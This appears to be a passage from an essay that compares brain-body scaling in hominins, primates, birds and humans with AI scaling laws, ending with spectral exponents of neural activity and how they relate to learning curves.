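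Hominin species' average weights run from about 30 to 88 kilograms, though, so the slope describes only a threefold range. The slope also depends on how much both brain and body size vary. Smaers and colleagues found that the variance in brain size was 6.45 times as large in hominins as in great apes, while the variance in body size was only 1.58 times as large, which makes the hominin line steep. The line for seals is as shallow as the great apes', mainly because seals' bodies came to vary so widely in size, probably as they adapted to life in the water.

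A line fitted through fossil species also mixes the effects of size and time. The averages in *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* show this clearly.

| Species | Average age of fossils (years) | Body mass | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo erectus* | 960,000 | 61.6 kg | 949 cm³ |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 290,000 | 60.5 kg | 1,282 cm³ |
| *Homo sapiens* (fossil) | 40,000 | 65.4 kg | 1,469 cm³ |

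From *H. erectus* to *H. sapiens*, body mass rises by 6% and brain volume by 55%. A line through those two points would have an exponent of about 7. A line from *H. erectus* to *H. heidelbergensis* would slope downward, because the later species had a slightly lighter body and a much larger brain. Neither slope is a rule for how brains scale with bodies, since nobody would expect a person who weighs 6% more than another to have a brain 55% larger.

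Living species have all evolved for the same amount of time, so a line across them mainly compares animals of different sizes. In a series of fossils, other changes over time that affected the brain, such as changes in diet or social life, can also alter the slope. The same problem would arise in a plot of loss against parameters for language models released in successive years. The later models would be larger, but they would also have had more data and better training methods, so the line would probably be steeper than one for models trained in the same way at different sizes.

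Time isn't the whole explanation, however. *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* includes two small-brained species that earlier studies had mostly left out, *H. floresiensis* and *H. naledi*, both of which lived within the last few hundred thousand years. The exponent across its seven *Homo* species was 1.27. Adults of *H. floresiensis* weighed about 30 kilograms, and the fitted line predicts a brain of about 440 cubic centimetres at that weight. The one known skull held 417 cubic centimetres. If brains had simply grown with time, such a recent species should have had a much larger brain.

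The slope is still very uncertain. For the 11 hominin species in the analysis by Smaers and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 1.46. The seven *Homo* averages in the newer study imply a range of roughly 0.7 to 1.8. Both ranges include 0.80, the exponent the newer study found across 224 living non-human primates. The newer study did find a significant difference between *Homo* and those primates, but its test treated related species as independent data points, and some of the study's averages come from a single fossil.

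Soon after the 2021 paper appeared, the blog post *Brain-body allometry revisited across mammals* questioned Smaers and colleagues' report that hominin brains grew while hominin bodies shrank. It suggested that this pattern came from averages for a handful of species and would disappear with more data. The newer study seems to support this, since larger-brained *Homo* species generally had larger bodies. But adding more species did not make the slope shallower.

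### Steeper lines from wider comparisons

The scaling exponent for primates depends heavily on which primates are included. Smaers and colleagues found exponents of 0.58 for lemurs and their relatives, 0.43 for baboons, macaques and their relatives, and 0.23 for the great apes. But a single line through all 224 living non-human primates has an exponent of 0.80, higher than that of any living primate group in their analysis.

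The exponent across several groups can be higher than the exponent within each group if the groups with larger bodies also have larger brains for their size. Suppose each group has an exponent of 0.5, and each is typically ten times heavier than the last, with brains twice as large at any given body mass. Average brain mass then increases from one group to the next by the square root of 10 times 2, or about 6.3. A line through the group averages would therefore have an exponent of 0.8, even though the exponent within every group is 0.5. The two studies also use different statistical methods, which may account for some of the gap.

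The line relating brain size to body size usually gets steeper as the comparison widens from close relatives to whole families and orders, and it is shallowest among members of one species. Biologists call this the taxon-level effect. Growth partly explains it in African apes. Large and small apes differ mainly in how much their bodies grow late in development, when their brains have almost stopped growing.

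Sutskever's chart compared a line across all mammals with a line within one small branch, so the two slopes weren't directly comparable. Correcting for this makes the hominins look more unusual, because a branch this narrow should have a shallow line, as the great apes do, and the hominin line is steep. Something did change in hominin evolution, but the slope alone doesn't show that a scaling rule changed.

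### One curve instead of many lines

Much of the variation between lineages may have a simpler cause, which is that the relation between brain and body mass isn't a power law at all. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, analysed 1,504 mammal species and found that a single curve fitted them much better than a separate straight line for each order. They added a squared term to the usual equation:

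log y = log k + a·log x + c·(log x)²

Here y is brain mass, x is body mass, and c is about −0.019. Because c is negative, the line bends, and each tenfold increase in body mass lowers the local exponent by about 0.04. The bend is barely visible over a small range of body masses, but mammals vary from bats of a few grams to whales of more than a hundred tonnes. Brain size changes about 44% less with body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest.

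Straight lines fitted to separate parts of a curve will have different slopes. Orders of large mammals should therefore have lower exponents than orders of small ones, as Venditti and colleagues found, even if they all follow the same curve. They think the curve explains the taxon-level effect too. Mammal lineages have tended to get larger over time, so the branches that separate distant relatives reach back to when mammals were smaller, and the curve is steeper at smaller sizes. The curve can't fully explain the primate figures above, though, because a straight line fitted to a flattening curve should be no steeper than the curve's steepest part.

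*Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) extended the analysis to 4,679 animal species, including birds, fish and insects, and found nearly the same curvature throughout. A straight line predicts that a sperm whale's brain weighs about 12 kilograms, while the curve predicts about 7. The actual weight is about 7.8 kilograms.

Baker and colleagues also looked for the source of the curve within 376 vertebrate species, using measurements from at least ten individuals of each. The exponent within a species averaged about 0.41, compared with 0.59 across species, and it tended to be lower in larger animals. When they allowed each species its own slope, the curvature across species disappeared. But the tendency is weak, and no one knows why it exists. Among species with positive slopes, body size explained only about 4% of the variation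 in slope. Venditti and colleagues had already tested metabolic rate and one measure of brain connectivity, and neither removed the curve.

Some researchers still prefer separate lines. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) argues that pooling groups at different levels gives misleading slopes. Dunbar sorted pairs of related primate species into five clusters, based on how long ago the two species split and how far their difference in brain size departed from what their difference in body size predicted. The human-chimpanzee pair formed its own cluster. But the sample is small, and because the plot has time on the horizontal axis, it doesn't directly test whether a single curve fits brain and body mass.

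The choice between a curve and separate lines matters less for hominins, because a curve that gets shallower with size can't produce an unusually steep line. Hominins weighed about as much as great apes, so on such a curve the two groups should have similar slopes. Venditti and colleagues did find that human brains evolved exceptionally fast. On the branch leading to humans, brain size relative to body size evolved 23 times faster than the background rate for mammals. They also found that relative brain size had tended to increase throughout more than 55 million years of primate evolution, so the rapid growth in hominins continued an older trend.

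### Growth within hominin species

Hominin brains could have grown because new species started out with larger ones, or because brains grew within each species over time. A single line through the fossils combines these two processes. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) separates them, using 285 skulls and 431 estimates of body mass. Because the dates, the body masses and the family tree are all uncertain, the team repeated each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible values.

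Between species, heavier hominins had larger brains. Once the analysis accounted for body mass, later species did not have detectably larger brains. Within species, later skulls were larger than earlier ones, while body mass had no detectable effect. This increase was faster in more recent species and fastest in Neanderthals.

If they are right, a steep line through species averages largely reflects brains growing over time. Within a species, heavier individuals did not have noticeably larger brains, so evolution was not following a steep rule linking brain size to body size. The slope came from how fast brains and bodies each happened to change.

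Researchers still dispute how steady the growth was. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* agrees that hominin brains grew about fourfold in seven million years, from around 350 millilitres to a peak of about 1,500, but points to long periods without change. It argues that a social or other process working within species should have produced a smoother rise. Part of the disagreement is about which fossils belong to which species, because reassigning a few large skulls can create or remove a trend. Püschel and colleagues tried several classifications and got similar results.

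Researchers agree more widely that growth sped up. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* found that models with acceleration fit the hominin record better than models without it. Dunbar finds that the australopithecines, the small-brained hominins that came before *Homo*, still fitted the pattern of other primates. He dates the upturn to about 2.5 million years ago, while *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* dates it to about 3 million years ago.

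In a 2017 talk, Sutskever suggested a cause. Once the main threat to our ancestors was other humans, slightly more intelligent individuals would have gained status, which would have raised the standard for everyone else. He compared this to self-play, in which a program improves by competing against copies of itself. Such a feedback loop would produce an accelerating trend, but Püschel and colleagues note that feedback between brains and culture, technology or language would too. Dunbar's explanation is also social, but the threat in it is predators rather than other humans. He reports that primates with larger brains for their bodies live in larger groups, and argues that the danger from predators favoured large groups, which then favoured large brains.

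The hominin line is not a good precedent for a new scaling law in AI. Sutskever's chart, like other anatomical plots, doesn't measure performance, and the brain mass on its vertical axis is closer to a resource. The steeper line means that hominins came to have more brain for each kilogram of body, much as a company might come to spend a larger share of its budget on training compute. When researchers plot human brain mass against the number of neurons instead of body mass, humans fall on the same line as other primates. That looks more like a large amount of ordinary scaling than a different kind of scaling. Researchers can check this only in living humans, because fossils don't preserve neurons, and the comparison doesn't show whether something else also changed, such as how the neurons were connected.

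### Are primate brains like transformers?

Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) offers an AI analogy for the packing of neurons. The essay is a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. In an appendix on subjects Patel felt he didn't understand well enough, the Believer argues that primates have a "really scalable" neural architecture compared with other animals, much as transformers scale better than older networks such as LSTMs. The Believer describes the evolution of primate brains as an accidental discovery of the bitter lesson, and thinks a brain three times larger, with some fine-tuning, could probably fix any basic limitation chimpanzees have.

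An LSTM reads text one token at a time and has to keep everything it may need later in a fixed-size memory. A transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers but fell behind on later ones. Transformers therefore perform better with the same number of parameters.

Because primates pack neurons densely, a large primate brain needs less mass for each additional neuron than a large rodent brain does. This doesn't show that a primate neuron adds more ability than a rodent neuron. The advantage is more like that of a denser memory chip, which lets engineers fit a larger network into the same machine without changing how loss falls as parameters increase.

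The comparison with transformers has some merit if brain mass is the scarce resource. Suppose an animal's errors fell as a power law in its number of neurons, with the same exponent p in rodents and primates. A brain a thousand times heavier would have about 100 times as many neurons in a rodent and about 450 times as many in a primate. The exponent relating errors to brain mass would then be p/1.50 in rodents and about a third larger, p/1.13, in primates. Primates would gain more from each doubling of brain mass but the same from each doubling of neurons. A transformer, by contrast, keeps its advantage over an LSTM even when the two have the same number of parameters.

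Patel's Believer also says that insectivores, such as shrews and moles, scale as badly as rodents, but the counts by Neves and colleagues show that they scale better. If packing neurons economically were enough to lead a lineage to large brains, moles should have been good candidates. The Believer's second explanation is that primates benefited greatly from small gains in intelligence because they had good eyesight, capable hands and clever companions to deal with. The argument has to rest mainly on this explanation, which concerns why primates kept adding neurons rather than what each neuron could do. To show that primates have the better architecture, researchers would have to find that they outperform other mammals with the same number of neurons, or that they gain more as the number increases.

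## Do bigger brains perform better, as bigger models do?

Among primates, species with larger brains tend to do better on tests of learning, memory and self-control. This relationship is the closest biological counterpart of an AI scaling law, because both relate size to performance. But nobody has measured a performance exponent for brains. Animal tests have no common measure of error, and species with bigger brains usually also live longer, learn for longer and have brains that differ in other ways.

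### Ranking the primates

A single test is a poor basis for comparing two species, since one may do better just because it has better eyesight or likes the reward more. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, addressed this by pooling published experiments on 24 genera (groups of closely related species) of non-human primates. The experiments covered nine kinds of problem and 30 procedures. In some, an animal had to move a piece of food along a bent wire, sometimes by first pushing it away from itself. In others, it had to choose which of several crossing strings was tied to the food.

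The researchers ranked the genera within each procedure, then used a statistical model to look for a general ability behind the rankings. No genus stood out on particular kinds of problem, but some did better overall, and great apes outperformed the other lineages. Differences in eyesight or motivation could explain this pattern only if they favoured the same animals in very different situations.

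Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that Deaner and three colleagues then compared eight measures of brain size, in a 2007 study, to find which best predicted the general scores. Whole-brain size and neocortex size predicted the scores about equally well, but the measures that corrected for body size did not. Deaner warned against ignoring body size completely. Men have larger brains than women on average, without any consistent difference in IQ, and elephants and whales have larger brains than people.

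*Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* objects that researchers still cannot coherently explain why absolute brain size should matter most. If a larger body takes up more of the brain's processing capacity, a species should have an advantage over a larger-bodied species with the same brain size.

The scores also can't be used to calculate a scaling exponent, because the researchers built them from rankings. A genus that comes first on a test by a small margin gets the same rank as one that comes first by a large margin.

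### Self-control in 36 species

MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave the same two tests to 567 animals from 36 species, mostly mammals. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes both tests. In the first, an animal learned to find food in one place, then watched someone move it to another. Searching the old place counted as an error. In the second, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then switched to a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go round to the open end again instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall.

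Absolute brain volume best predicted success, but this result depends mainly on monkeys and apes. According to *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, the correlation was significant in that group (p < 0.01) but not in other mammals (p = 0.71). On the first test, only monkeys and apes clearly did better than random choice among the three cups. The comparison included only three bird species and one rodent, so it may have missed real ability in those groups.

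Critics also doubt that the tests measure self-control. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that the results give no insight into how self-control evolved, because holding back a useless movement is much less demanding than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* similarly questions the cylinder test. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a better reward, so their poor score could mean that the test is flawed.

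### The nearest thing to a measured slope

Van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, analysed the results of a test that the ManyPrimates research collaboration had given to 421 animals from 41 species. An experimenter hid food under one of three identical cups, and the animal chose a cup after 0, 15 or 30 seconds. Van Schaik and colleagues found a link between the scores and brain mass, whereas ManyPrimates had found no link with any of 11 features of the species' lives, including diet, group size and home range.

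The link was clearest in the 11 species with at least ten animals tested. The proportion of correct choices rose by 0.114 for each unit of the natural logarithm of brain mass, with a 95% range of 0.074 to 0.150. On average, species with brains twice as heavy made about 8 more correct choices per hundred. Across all 41 species, the slope was almost the same, at 0.111, but the scatter was much greater.

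This slope comes from fitting a straight line, not a power law, to score against the logarithm of brain mass, so it is not a performance exponent. The fit's predicted scores are easy to convert into errors, though.

| Brain mass | Predicted correct | Predicted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 40% | 60% |
| 100 g | 66% | 34% |
| 400 g (about a great ape's) | 82% | 18% |

Errors fall with an exponent of about 0.25 between the first two rows and about 0.45 between the last two, so no single exponent fits. The line also can't extend very far, since it drops to chance at about 6 grams and reaches a perfect score at about 1.9 kilograms.

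The slope may not describe memory. The larger-brained species were already ahead when there was no delay, and the gap stayed about the same as the delay grew. If larger brains simply remembered better, all species should have done well with no delay, and the gap should have widened with longer delays. Van Schaik and colleagues suspect that the larger-brained species paid more attention to where the food went. They cite an earlier experiment in which monkeys did much better with nine boxes than with two, apparently because they hadn't watched closely when there were only two.

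If brain size has a general effect, no single region should predict scores better than the whole brain, and none clearly did. The effect may also extend beyond intelligence. *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (2026) reports that brain size predicts primates' sensory and motor abilities about as strongly as their cognition. Bigger brains seem to go with more of everything a brain does, so a test of one ability would measure only part of the difference.

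There are also exceptions. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* cites a study in which mouse lemurs, with brains 1/200th the size of monkeys' brains, did as well as the monkeys on a set of primate intelligence tests.

### Small-brained birds

Brain mass predicts performance less well when the comparison includes animals other than mammals. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds matched great apes on the cylinder test. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that an even smaller songbird also did well.

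Birds pack their neurons densely, which partly explains the tie. According to *Bird brains*, the brains of songbirds and parrots contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass, with more of them in the forebrain. But a raven's brain weighs around 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, so density makes up for only a small part of the difference. A likelier reason for the tie is that the cylinder test is too easy to show which species is more able, since both get nearly everything right.

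Records of wild birds avoid that ceiling. Daniel Sol, Louis Lefebvre and colleagues obtained neuron counts for 111 species and compared them with more than 4,400 published reports of birds eating a new food or feeding in a new way. They allowed for shared ancestry and for how much ornithologists had studied each species. Among the 99 species in the comparison, those with more neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that serves many of the same functions as a mammal's cortex, tended to innovate more. The number of neurons in the brainstem predicted innovation less well. Innovation did not increase with neuron density, which suggests that the total number of neurons matters more than how densely they are packed.

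Earlier work had found that innovation in birds correlates with brain size relative to the body, not with absolute brain size. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* explains this by pointing to ostriches, emus and turkeys, which have large brains because they have large bodies, but rarely innovate. Sol and colleagues reconcile the two measures by arguing that selection for intelligence adds neurons to the pallium, which makes up much of the brain, so the brain grows both in absolute size and relative to the body.

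*Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found no correlation between brain size and innovation in 144 species that people had introduced to new regions. The three correlations ranged from −0.09 to −0.01. These simple correlations don't account for shared ancestry, so they are weaker evidence than the analysis by Sol and colleagues, but a strong and universal law should still have produced a detectable correlation.

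### Elephants and whales

Neuron counts can explain why elephants don't outperform humans despite having bigger brains. *The elephant brain in numbers* reports that an elephant's brain has three to four times the mass of a human's. But most of its neurons are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has only about 5.6 billion, roughly a third of the human number. Lefebvre makes the same point in the University of Barcelona's *Quantification of neuron numbers in over hundred avian species*.

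Scott Alexander's *Neurons And Intelligence* finds that a list of animals ordered by cortical neurons matches most people's idea of which are clever, except for pilot whales. The essay cites an estimate of 37 billion neurons in the pilot whale's cortex, more than twice the human number, which is harder to explain. It also describes a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which participants rated the intelligence of various behaviours without knowing which animal did them. They rated birds about as highly as primates with similar numbers of neurons.

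Alexander quotes a possible explanation for the whales from the neuroscientists Dicke and Roth. They argue that intelligence depends on how quickly a brain can process information, which is affected by the number of neurons, their spacing and the speed of their fibres. Whales have a thin cortex with widely spaced neurons and slow fibres, while crows and parrots have small, closely packed neurons. This is plausible, but each factor added to explain an exception makes the theory harder to test, because there are only a few large-brained lineages to test it on. *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals* adds that how neurons are connected may matter at least as much as how many there are, and that research on this in marine mammals has barely begun.

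Some critics think the search for a brain measure that predicts intelligence is misguided. Healy argues in *Adding the neuro to cognition* that brain size is a doubtful proxy for cognition, since much of the brain does other things. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* accepts that neuron counts matter but considers the relation too noisy to infer an animal's behaviour from its count. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* goes further and rejects the idea that brains are general-purpose computers that differ mainly in capacity. On that view, crow and monkey intelligence are partly different things and can't be plotted on a single axis.

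Among primates, the evidence is strong enough to show that some general ability improves with brain size. Across orders, the critics have the better case, because the best predictor changes from absolute brain size in primates to relative brain size or neuron number in birds.

### Brain volume and test scores in people

Comparing people removes some of these difficulties. Human brains share nearly the same design, everyone can take the same test, and the samples are much larger. In 2019 Gideon Nave and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and reasoning scores in 13,608 adults from UK Biobank, a British national database, after adjusting for sex, age, height and social background. Simon Cox and colleagues used the same database but combined four tests into one general score, and found a correlation of 0.28. In 2022 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 86 studies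 of more than 26,000 people and concluded that most reasonable estimates are in the mid-0.20s.

A correlation of 0.25 means differences in brain volume account for about 6% of the variation in scores. Brain volume typically varies by around 10% from the average, so a person with a brain 10% larger than average should score about 4 IQ points higher, though individual scores vary widely around that figure.

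Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that individual differences in ability are puzzling if scaling laws apply to brains. The largest healthy human brains are seldom twice the size of the smallest, and doubling a language model's parameters reduces its loss only modestly. Yet people differ enormously in what they can do, and someone who is good at one kind of mental task tends to be good at others. If brains followed anything like AI scaling laws, size alone should produce much smaller differences than these.

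The low correlation suggests that size isn't the main cause. People also differ in the insulation of their nerve fibres, in how well their cells produce energy and in how many harmful mutations they carry. To fit a scaling law, AI researchers train the same design at several sizes and keep the other settings as close to ideal as they can. A sample of people is more like a set of models of nearly equal size, each trained with different settings and a few faults. Most of the variation in such a set would come from the settings and faults, which change the scaling law's coefficient, so a researcher would struggle to detect its exponent.

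The differences may also be smaller than they look. IQ is a relative scale on which 15 points is always one standard deviation, however large the underlying differences are. Difficult tasks can then magnify a small advantage, as in the earlier example of a task that requires 20 correct steps in a row. A scientist who is slightly less likely to make a mistake at each step could solve many more problems.

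### Why brains have no performance exponent

Researchers can train neural networks that differ only in size on the same data and compare them on the same loss, but they can't run this experiment on brains.

Loss has a fixed meaning, so models tested on the same text can be compared by their loss. Animal studies use ranks, counts of innovations and percentages correct. These could be converted into error rates, but the exponent would depend on the test's difficulty. Suppose the error rate on an easy test is the square of the error rate on a harder one, so that 50% on the harder test corresponds to 25% on the easy one. The exponent from the easy test would be twice as large for the same brains.

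Brain size also never changes by itself. A chimpanzee has a larger brain than a marmoset, but it also has a longer childhood, a different diet, more dexterous hands and companions who know more. Carel van Schaik told Grand Valley State University that larger animals may gain more from intelligence because they live longer and have more time to use what they learn. If so, there is an evolutionary reason for brain size and experience to increase together. A slope between brain mass and test scores combines the effects of the biological equivalents of parameters, data and design, and statistical correction for shared ancestry doesn't separate them.

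### Would a brain twice the size take 60 years to train?

Some writers have tried to get round the missing exponent by borrowing one from AI. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, imagines a person with a brain twice the normal size and uses two scaling rules to work out what would happen. The first compares two fully trained networks, A and B, that differ only in their number of parameters, N:

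P_A / (P_A + P_B) ≈ N_A / (N_A + N_B)

Here P is performance. Gros takes the rule from experiments on programs that play board games. In those experiments, the left side of the equation is the probability that A beats B. A network with twice as many parameters as its opponent would win two games out of three.

The second rule is that training compute grows as N². Gros assumes that an ordinary brain takes 15 years to train, so a brain twice as large would need four times as long, or 60 years. Gros adds that networks improve little during most of their training and then quickly near the end. The person with the larger brain would therefore be behind everyone else for the first 40 or 50 years, which might explain why evolution never produced such brains. Gros accepts that something else, such as the energy a brain uses, may have limited brain size.

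The step from compute to years is weak, because four times the compute takes four times as long only if the hardware stays the same. A brain twice the size has about twice as many synapses working at once, so it does about twice as much computation each year and would need 30 years rather than 60. The Chinchilla recipe also gives 30 years, because twice as many parameters call for about twice as much data, and a person with a larger brain would still take in experience at the ordinary rate.

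In the Chinchilla formula, the larger of two models has the lower predicted loss after any given amount of data, even when that amount is less than ideal for its size. Starting from a model of Chinchilla's size and training, doubling the parameters alone would cut the reducible loss by about 11%, and doubling both parameters and data would cut it by about 22%. If brains followed this formula, the person with the doubled brain would not have to wait 30 years to benefit from it. They would already be ahead at 15 and would have more left to gain.

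The late rise in performance is also doubtful as a general rule. A language model's loss falls fastest early in training, although particular abilities can appear late.

Differences in brain size among people allow a rough test of Gros's rule. By that rule, someone with a brain 10% larger than average would need 21% more time to train, finishing at about 18 instead of 15. Children with larger brains should then be behind other children of the same age. But a 2015 analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues found that brain volume correlated positively with test scores in children as well as adults. This result shows no sign of the delay that Gros predicts, though a 10% difference is too small to show that a brain of twice the size would develop normally.

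### Brain size multiplied by learning time

Jacob Cannell proposed a simpler model in 2022, which treats brains and artificial networks alike:

P = C × T

C is the amount of computation a system does per unit of time, T is how long it learns, and P is the total computation, or training compute. Cannell claims that the capability of the best systems is proportional to P, provided that the system's memory and its data grow roughly in step. These are some of Cannell's estimates.

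| System | P (operations) |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 |
| Human | 10^25 |

The order looks sensible, and the model has the advantage of including learning time, which comparisons of brain size leave out. It also treats design as secondary. Cannell argues that humans' enlarged primate brain and long childhood together made language and culture possible. These then let each person learn from the condensed experience of earlier generations, which no other animal can do. From the same table, Cannell forecast that AI would reach roughly human ability between 2026 and 2032, but allowed that this might need new algorithms as well as more compute.

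The table is weak evidence for a scaling law. Cannell puts the uncertainty in each brain's figure at about a factor of ten, and the estimates span 14 orders of magnitude, so almost any measure of size would put the worm, the bee and the human in the right order. Cannell's full table describes capability in words, such as "Tools, plans, self-recognition" for the raven. We can rank these descriptions, but we can't use them to check whether capability is proportional to P or to its square root.

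The pilot whale is a better test. Cannell notes that pilot whales mature about 50% faster than humans, which would lower T. But they have more than twice as many cortical neurons, so if each neuron does a similar amount of computation, a whale's P is at least as large as a human's even if it matures in half the time. Cannell therefore adds that the open ocean offers less to learn and few chances to use tools. That may be true, but it concerns the quality of the data, which the formula leaves out.

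### Do the rules for efficient training apply to brains?

Some people have used the Chinchilla recipe to argue that the human brain is too large for the amount of data a person receives in a lifetime. If so, a larger brain would bring little benefit without a longer childhood. Whether the argument holds depends almost entirely on how one converts synapses into parameters and experience into tokens.

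Suppose that one synapse counts as one parameter, despite the differences between them. A human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, so at the recommended 20 tokens per parameter it would need 2 × 10^15 tokens, or about 2 million per second for the first 30 years of life. Whether people receive that much data depends on what counts as a token. If only words count, they fall short by a factor of about a million. But the two optic nerves together have around 2 million fibres, and if each fibre delivers one token per second, the brain gets about the recommended amount. Cannell's two estimates of the data received by the language areas of the cortex also differ, by a factor of about 17,000.

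A more basic objection is that natural selection did not minimise compute. The Chinchilla recipe is for a developer who pays for compute and doesn't care whether it goes on a larger model or a longer training run. For an animal, the two have very different drawbacks. A larger brain needs more food every day and makes birth more dangerous, while a longer childhood delays reproduction and increases the chance of being killed before it. Selection would balance these drawbacks against the benefits of intelligence, and there is no reason to expect the best balance for a primate to be 20 tokens per parameter.

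A brain could therefore be far from the compute-optimal ratio and still be well adapted. It might learn more from the same total compute if it were much smaller and trained for much longer, but an animal that needed centuries to grow up would die before it could reproduce. It is also unclear how much training to count. If evolution supplied part of what a brain knows, through its wiring at birth and its innate drives, a lifetime of experience is only part of the training data. A brain that looks too large for the experience it gets in childhood could be too small once evolution's contribution is included.

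Developers often depart from Chinchilla's ratio of training text to model size. A company that expects millions of people to use a model may train a smaller one on far more text than the ratio suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. A brain also has to run every day of its owner's life, so the resources needed to run it probably shaped its size more than those needed to train it.

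## Do brains and artificial networks share an exponent in their activity?

Researchers can measure a spectral exponent the same way in brains and artificial networks, unlike a performance exponent. In both, the variance of activity often falls roughly as a power law from the largest pattern to the smallest, and several studies have found exponents close to 1. But the value depends on the recording method, how researchers remove noise, and whether they analyze all of a brain's activity or only its response to images. Different analyses of one set of recordings have produced exponents from 0.5 to 1.2.

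### Splitting activity into patterns

Suppose a researcher shows a mouse thousands of images and records how strongly each of 10,000 neurons responds. The responses to each image form a list of 10,000 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 10,000-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these points are most spread out. That direction is a pattern of activity in which some neurons become more active together while others become less active. Each later direction is the one with the most spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. The spread along a direction is measured by its variance, and the ranked list of variances is the spectrum.

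Real populations of neurons fall between two extremes. If all the neurons rose and fell together, the first pattern would have all the variance. If they varied equally and independently, every pattern would have the same variance and the exponent would be 0.

| Spectral exponent | Variance of the 100th pattern, relative to the first | Share of variance in the ten largest of 10,000 patterns |
|---|---|---|
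| 0.5 | 1/10 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1/100 | 30% |
| 2 | 1/10,000 | 94% |

A low exponent leaves more variance for encoding fine distinctions between images. With a high exponent, neurons' responses are largely redundant, so the population encodes fewer of these distinctions but is less affected by noise in any one neuron.

### An exponent near 1 in the mouse

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice viewing 2,800 photographs, each shown twice. Much of a neuron's activity is unrelated to the image, so the team analyzed only the part of the response that recurred on the second showing. The variance of the nth-largest pattern in that activity fell as about 1/n, an exponent of about 1.

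Photographs also have a power-law spectrum, and the neurons' activity might have just reflected it. To test this, the researchers flattened the images' spectrum, but the power law in the neurons' activity remained.

They explained the value of 1 as a compromise. A lower exponent would let the neurons carry more information, but it would also give more variance to the smallest patterns of activity, which respond to the finest details of an image. With too much variance there, two nearly identical images could produce very different activity. For activity to change smoothly as the image changes, the exponent must be greater than 1 + 2/d, where d is the number of independent ways in which the images can vary. Images of stripes that vary only in angle have a d of 1, so the limit is 3. For images that vary in eight ways, the limit is 1.25, and photographs vary in so many ways that their limit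 is barely above 1.

The theory therefore predicts a higher exponent for simpler images. Stringer and colleagues found a higher exponent when they showed mice simplified images, and Morales, Di Santo and Muñoz (2021), in *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity*, found the same trend in their own analysis of the data. This trend is better evidence for the theory than the exponent of 1 alone, because many theories could produce that single value.

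The explanation still has problems. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, point out that the proof concerns a population whose number of neurons tends to infinity, and that a spectrum falling only slightly faster than 1/n has no obvious benefit. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, prove that a large population can encode its inputs well even when its responses are not smooth. They derive the same power law from a different compromise, between the information neurons carry and the energy they use.

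### From a spectrum to a learning curve

In some simplified networks, the spectral exponent determines a performance exponent. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) derives this for a model that has a fixed set of features and learns only how much weight to give each one. Kernel regression, a standard statistical method, works this way, and so do extremely wide neural networks trained in small steps.

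The simplest version of the result makes four assumptions:

- The variance of the model's ith largest feature pattern is i^−(1+α), so the spectral exponent is 1 + α.
- The correct answers are a weighted sum of the same patterns, with random weights that are about as large for small patterns as for large ones.
- The answers contain no noise.
- Training minimises the squared error and fits every example exactly.

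With D training examples, the model can learn roughly the D largest patterns. Its remaining error is the variance of all the patterns it has missed:

1/(D+1)^(1+α) + 1/(D+2)^(1+α) + … ≈ D^(−α)/α

The data exponent is therefore α, which is the spectral exponent minus 1. Bahri and colleagues show by a longer calculation that this rule holds even when the model doesn't learn the patterns strictly in order.

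| Spectral exponent | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 times as much |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 times as much |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 32 times as much |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1,024 times as much |

A spectrum like the one reported for mouse V1 would make learning extremely slow in this setting, because much of the variance lies in small patterns that the model learns last. These patterns give the representation its rich detail, but they also make arbitrary tasks hard to learn from it.

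But most useful tasks aren't arbitrary. If a task depends mainly on the largest patterns, the squared weights also fall with rank i, say as i^−b. The same sum then gives a data exponent of a + b − 1, where a is the spectral exponent (a separate limit applies to very easy tasks). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the data exponent is 0.5, so four times as much data halves the error. We therefore can't predict a learning curve from the spectrum without some measure of the task's difficulty.

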